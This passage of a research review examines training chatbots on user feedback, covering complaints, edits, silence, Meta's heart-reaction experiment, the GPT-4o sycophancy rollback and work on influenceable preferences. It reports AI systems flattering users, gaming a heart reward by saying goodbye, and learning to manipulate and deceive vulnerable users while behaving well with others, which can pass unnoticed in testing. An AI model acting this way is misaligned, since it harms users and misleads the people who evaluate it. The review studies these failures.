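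Other recent methods keep a separate grading step. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines users' comments with their long-term chat history, and reports better results for individual users than strong alternatives. *WildReward* (2026) uses a model to grade how satisfied the user seems in their next message. If the message is unclear, such as "Okay, next question", the instructions allow the model to grade the answer's quality instead. The label then reflects the model's judgment, although the purpose was to learn the user's.

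### How useful a complaint is

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message in 109 conversations. Later in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o mini detected only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Newer models would probably do better.

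Praise was rare and misleading. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because some users thank a chatbot for answering something it should have refused. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints.

The researchers had GPT-4o mini answer the same requests again, once with the user's complaint and once from scratch. A reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in only 48% of pairs, even when it could see the complaint. They then trained two small models on each set of answers. Using the complaints improved results on short questions in three of four comparisons, but worsened them on longer and more complex questions in all four. One possible reason is that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows detailed instructions less closely.

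Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that the judges were at fault, not the complaints. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant a single error in good answers, for example by deleting the condition in a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, with or without a message explaining how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test with real complaints.

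| Model and type of problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at real complaints that a model had resolved when it revised with the feedback but not when it revised without it. An AI judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint preferred the successful one in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Judges seem to miss the same errors that models miss when they revise, and to favor changes in style.

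The results for planted errors are convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong. Even a message saying only that there was a problem helped, by 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. The results for real complaints are less convincing. The test measured whether the revision addressed the complaint, so a model that had seen the complaint was bound to have an advantage. The automatic verdicts also agreed only weakly with a human's.

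Complaints also often reflect one user's preferences. An AI model classified only 48% of the real complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who gets a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan reveals something important about what they want, but very little about what the next user wants.

### Learning from edits

Edits are more specific than most complaints, and people make them for their own purposes. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train on an edited email:

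- Treat the edited email as the right answer. This works poorly if the user fixed the worst sentence and left other flaws alone.
- Treat the edited email as better than the draft. This can be true even if both are bad.
- Treat the amount of editing as a cost, and train the assistant to keep it low.

They prove that the best way to train a model depends on the user and the data, so they train one model each way, try them all on the current user, and gradually favor the one whose output the user edits least.

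The amount of editing is a crude measure of how bad a draft was. Deleting "not" is a single edit, but it may fix the most serious error in the email. An untouched draft counts as needing no edits, even if the user abandoned it and wrote to the recipient from another account. A developer would need to check whether the user sent the draft.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns from users' edits without changing the model. It writes a short description of the preferences the edits suggest, such as brief bullet points, and adds it to the prompt for similar documents later. In tests with GPT-4 simulating the user, this reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

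This approach has the advantage that users can read the description and correct it. Their edits then count as evidence, and what they say about themselves overrides the program's description. However, the test with real people was small and somewhat artificial. Three people edited summaries to fit preferences that the researchers had assigned to them. They made about twice as many changes as they did when the program had the correct description.

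### Users who stay silent

Most answers get no reaction at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* deals with this by assuming that a user copies an answer only if they like it and it is the kind of answer they would copy. One part of the model estimates the chance *q* that the user likes the answer. Another estimates the chance *t* that they would copy such an answer if they liked it. If they don't copy it, the chance that they liked it anyway is

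*q*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *qt*).

Suppose *q* is 60% for both a block of code and some kind words. If *t* is 90% for the code, a user who doesn't copy it has only a 13% chance of having liked it. If *t* is 10% for the kind words, a user who doesn't react to them still has a 57% chance of having liked them. Not reacting is therefore strong evidence that a user didn't like the code, but very weak evidence that they didn't like the kind words.

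On one set of ratings, this method explained 52% of the variation, compared with 15% when the researchers counted silence as dislike. But they had simulated the copying from explicit ratings, using the method's own assumption about when people copy. Real users also copy answers they dislike, for example to show a friend a ridiculous mistake.

A deeper problem is that the logs record only how often people copy, which is *q* × *t*. A 6% copying rate could mean that 60% of users liked the answer and 10% of those copied it, or that 10% liked it and 60% of those copied it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method has already separated *q* from *t* correctly. This resembles the earlier ambiguity between how strongly people prefer something and how reliably they choose it. Mouse movements of the kind Chang and colleagues recorded might show whether a silent user read the answer,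 but asking a random sample of silent users would be a more direct check.

### Training on hearts

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions is the most detailed public example of a company training a deployed chatbot on user approval. Han and colleagues chose this reaction partly because it correlated with users returning. New users whose share of messages marked "Love" was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that a chatbot that earned more "Love" reactions would bring more people back.

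They trained a reward model that predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users left hearts. They then trained a chatbot on this score together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in live use.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
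|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart.

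Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving, and in one case answered a greeting with a farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A system trained on viewing time would be more likely to drag conversations out. In both cases, the training rewards something that accompanies user satisfaction, and the system learns to produce it without satisfying the user.

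### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the old version on April 28. The company explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 29) and more fully in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2).

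The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It thought the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

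OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the new version based on the favorable results, a decision it later called wrong. Asking more users for a quick opinion would probably not have helped, since quick opinions had contributed to the problem.

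A thumbs-up is a stated judgment, although people sometimes cite this episode as a failure of implicit signals. Users give it within seconds, usually before they have acted on the advice or checked whether it was right. The episode is therefore evidence against training on quick approval. It provides little evidence about edits, which take more effort and often correct something specific, and none about judgments people reach after reflection. It is also weak evidence about how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did by themselves, because OpenAI published no comparison that separated them from the other changes.

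### Raising the score by changing the person

A chatbot that learns from reactions can improve its score by giving people what they want or by changing them so that they react more favorably. Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyze the second possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person's state of mind θ can change over time, and the system's actions can affect both θ and the world. *R*<sub>θ</sub> is the reward that a person in state θ would assign to what the system does.

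In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, three rounds look like this:

| What the system does, and who judges it | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows conspiracies, judged by Bob at the time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
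| Shows conspiracies, judged by Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Leaves Bob alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead. It can do this without misreading him, because he really does like the later videos.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he were already a believer when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracies and wouldn't help him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a therapy chatbot learns a client's wishes while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought.

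They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Some encourage influence that people would object to, while others are so cautious that they often require the system to do nothing. Having the system plan less far ahead reduces some of the bad incentives but can create others. They also point out that with a different story, the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome. A student may hate the first month of piano lessons and later be glad of them, so the numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish teaching from propaganda.

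As with adaptive preferences, asking people doesn't avoid the problem, because once Bob believes the conspiracies, he would press thumbs-up and give them five stars in a survey. Asking him to reflect would help only if reflection could undo the influence. Evidence from before the influence began and the views of people the system hasn't reached are both useful, but neither should always override what Bob thinks now.

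#### Singling out susceptible users

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

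Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative answer gains 1 point of approval from each of them but loses 1 point with anyone else. Giving that answer to everyone would change the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but giving it only to the vulnerable users would raise the average by 0.02. A company that tested the model on 50 random users would expect to include only one vulnerable person, and might well conclude that the model was safe.

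Extra safety training and AI judges that filtered the training data helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler. The main limitation is that the users were simulated. Real vulnerable people may be harder for a model to recognize, and real feedback is much rarer and noisier, so a deployed model might learn manipulation more slowly or not at all.

#### Ratings from real conversations

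In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's view of reality or weaken their ability to judge and act for themselves. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that others are persecuting them, declare a partner at fault after hearing only one side, or write an entire personal message that the user then seems to send unchanged.

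Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and they increased over time. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Training on those ratings without other safeguards would therefore risk encouraging the behavior.

This is a correlation among users who chose to leave a rating, and the study measured potential for harm rather than actual harm. Some users may have been right to value a firm opinion or a well-written message. But the finding fits the simulation and the GPT-4o episode, and it comes from real users outside an experiment.

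### Paid raters and written principles

Training on paid raters' judgments doesn't remove the bias toward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an earlier team led by Sharma analyzed people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a user's misconception over one that corrected it. Longer answers also often received higher scores in two studies cited by Chang and colleagues.

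Paid raters have some advantages over users. They can follow guidelines, check facts and compare two answers, and they have no personal stake in whether a chatbot praises a stranger's business plan. In Meta's experiment, the scores based on raters' judgments limited the damage from hearts. But these advantages depend on clear instructions and enough time, and a rater who has 30 seconds to judge a long answer has little advantage over a user clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

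Developers can also write down how a chatbot should behave. Shi and colleagues describe *constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, in which a model revises its own answers to fit a list of principles. Developers can include a principle against flattery even if every user enjoys it. However, the model has to interpret the principles, and Shi and colleagues warn that training a model on its own feedback can reinforce its biases. The principles also express the views of their writers, who may know little about what a particular user needs.

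A principle also has little effect if nobody checks whether the model follows it. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its published guidelines already prohibited sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it.

Developers could also use stated standards to limit how much reward a system gets from reactions. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer for heart reactions only when it also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. A chatbot could then earn a reward for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.
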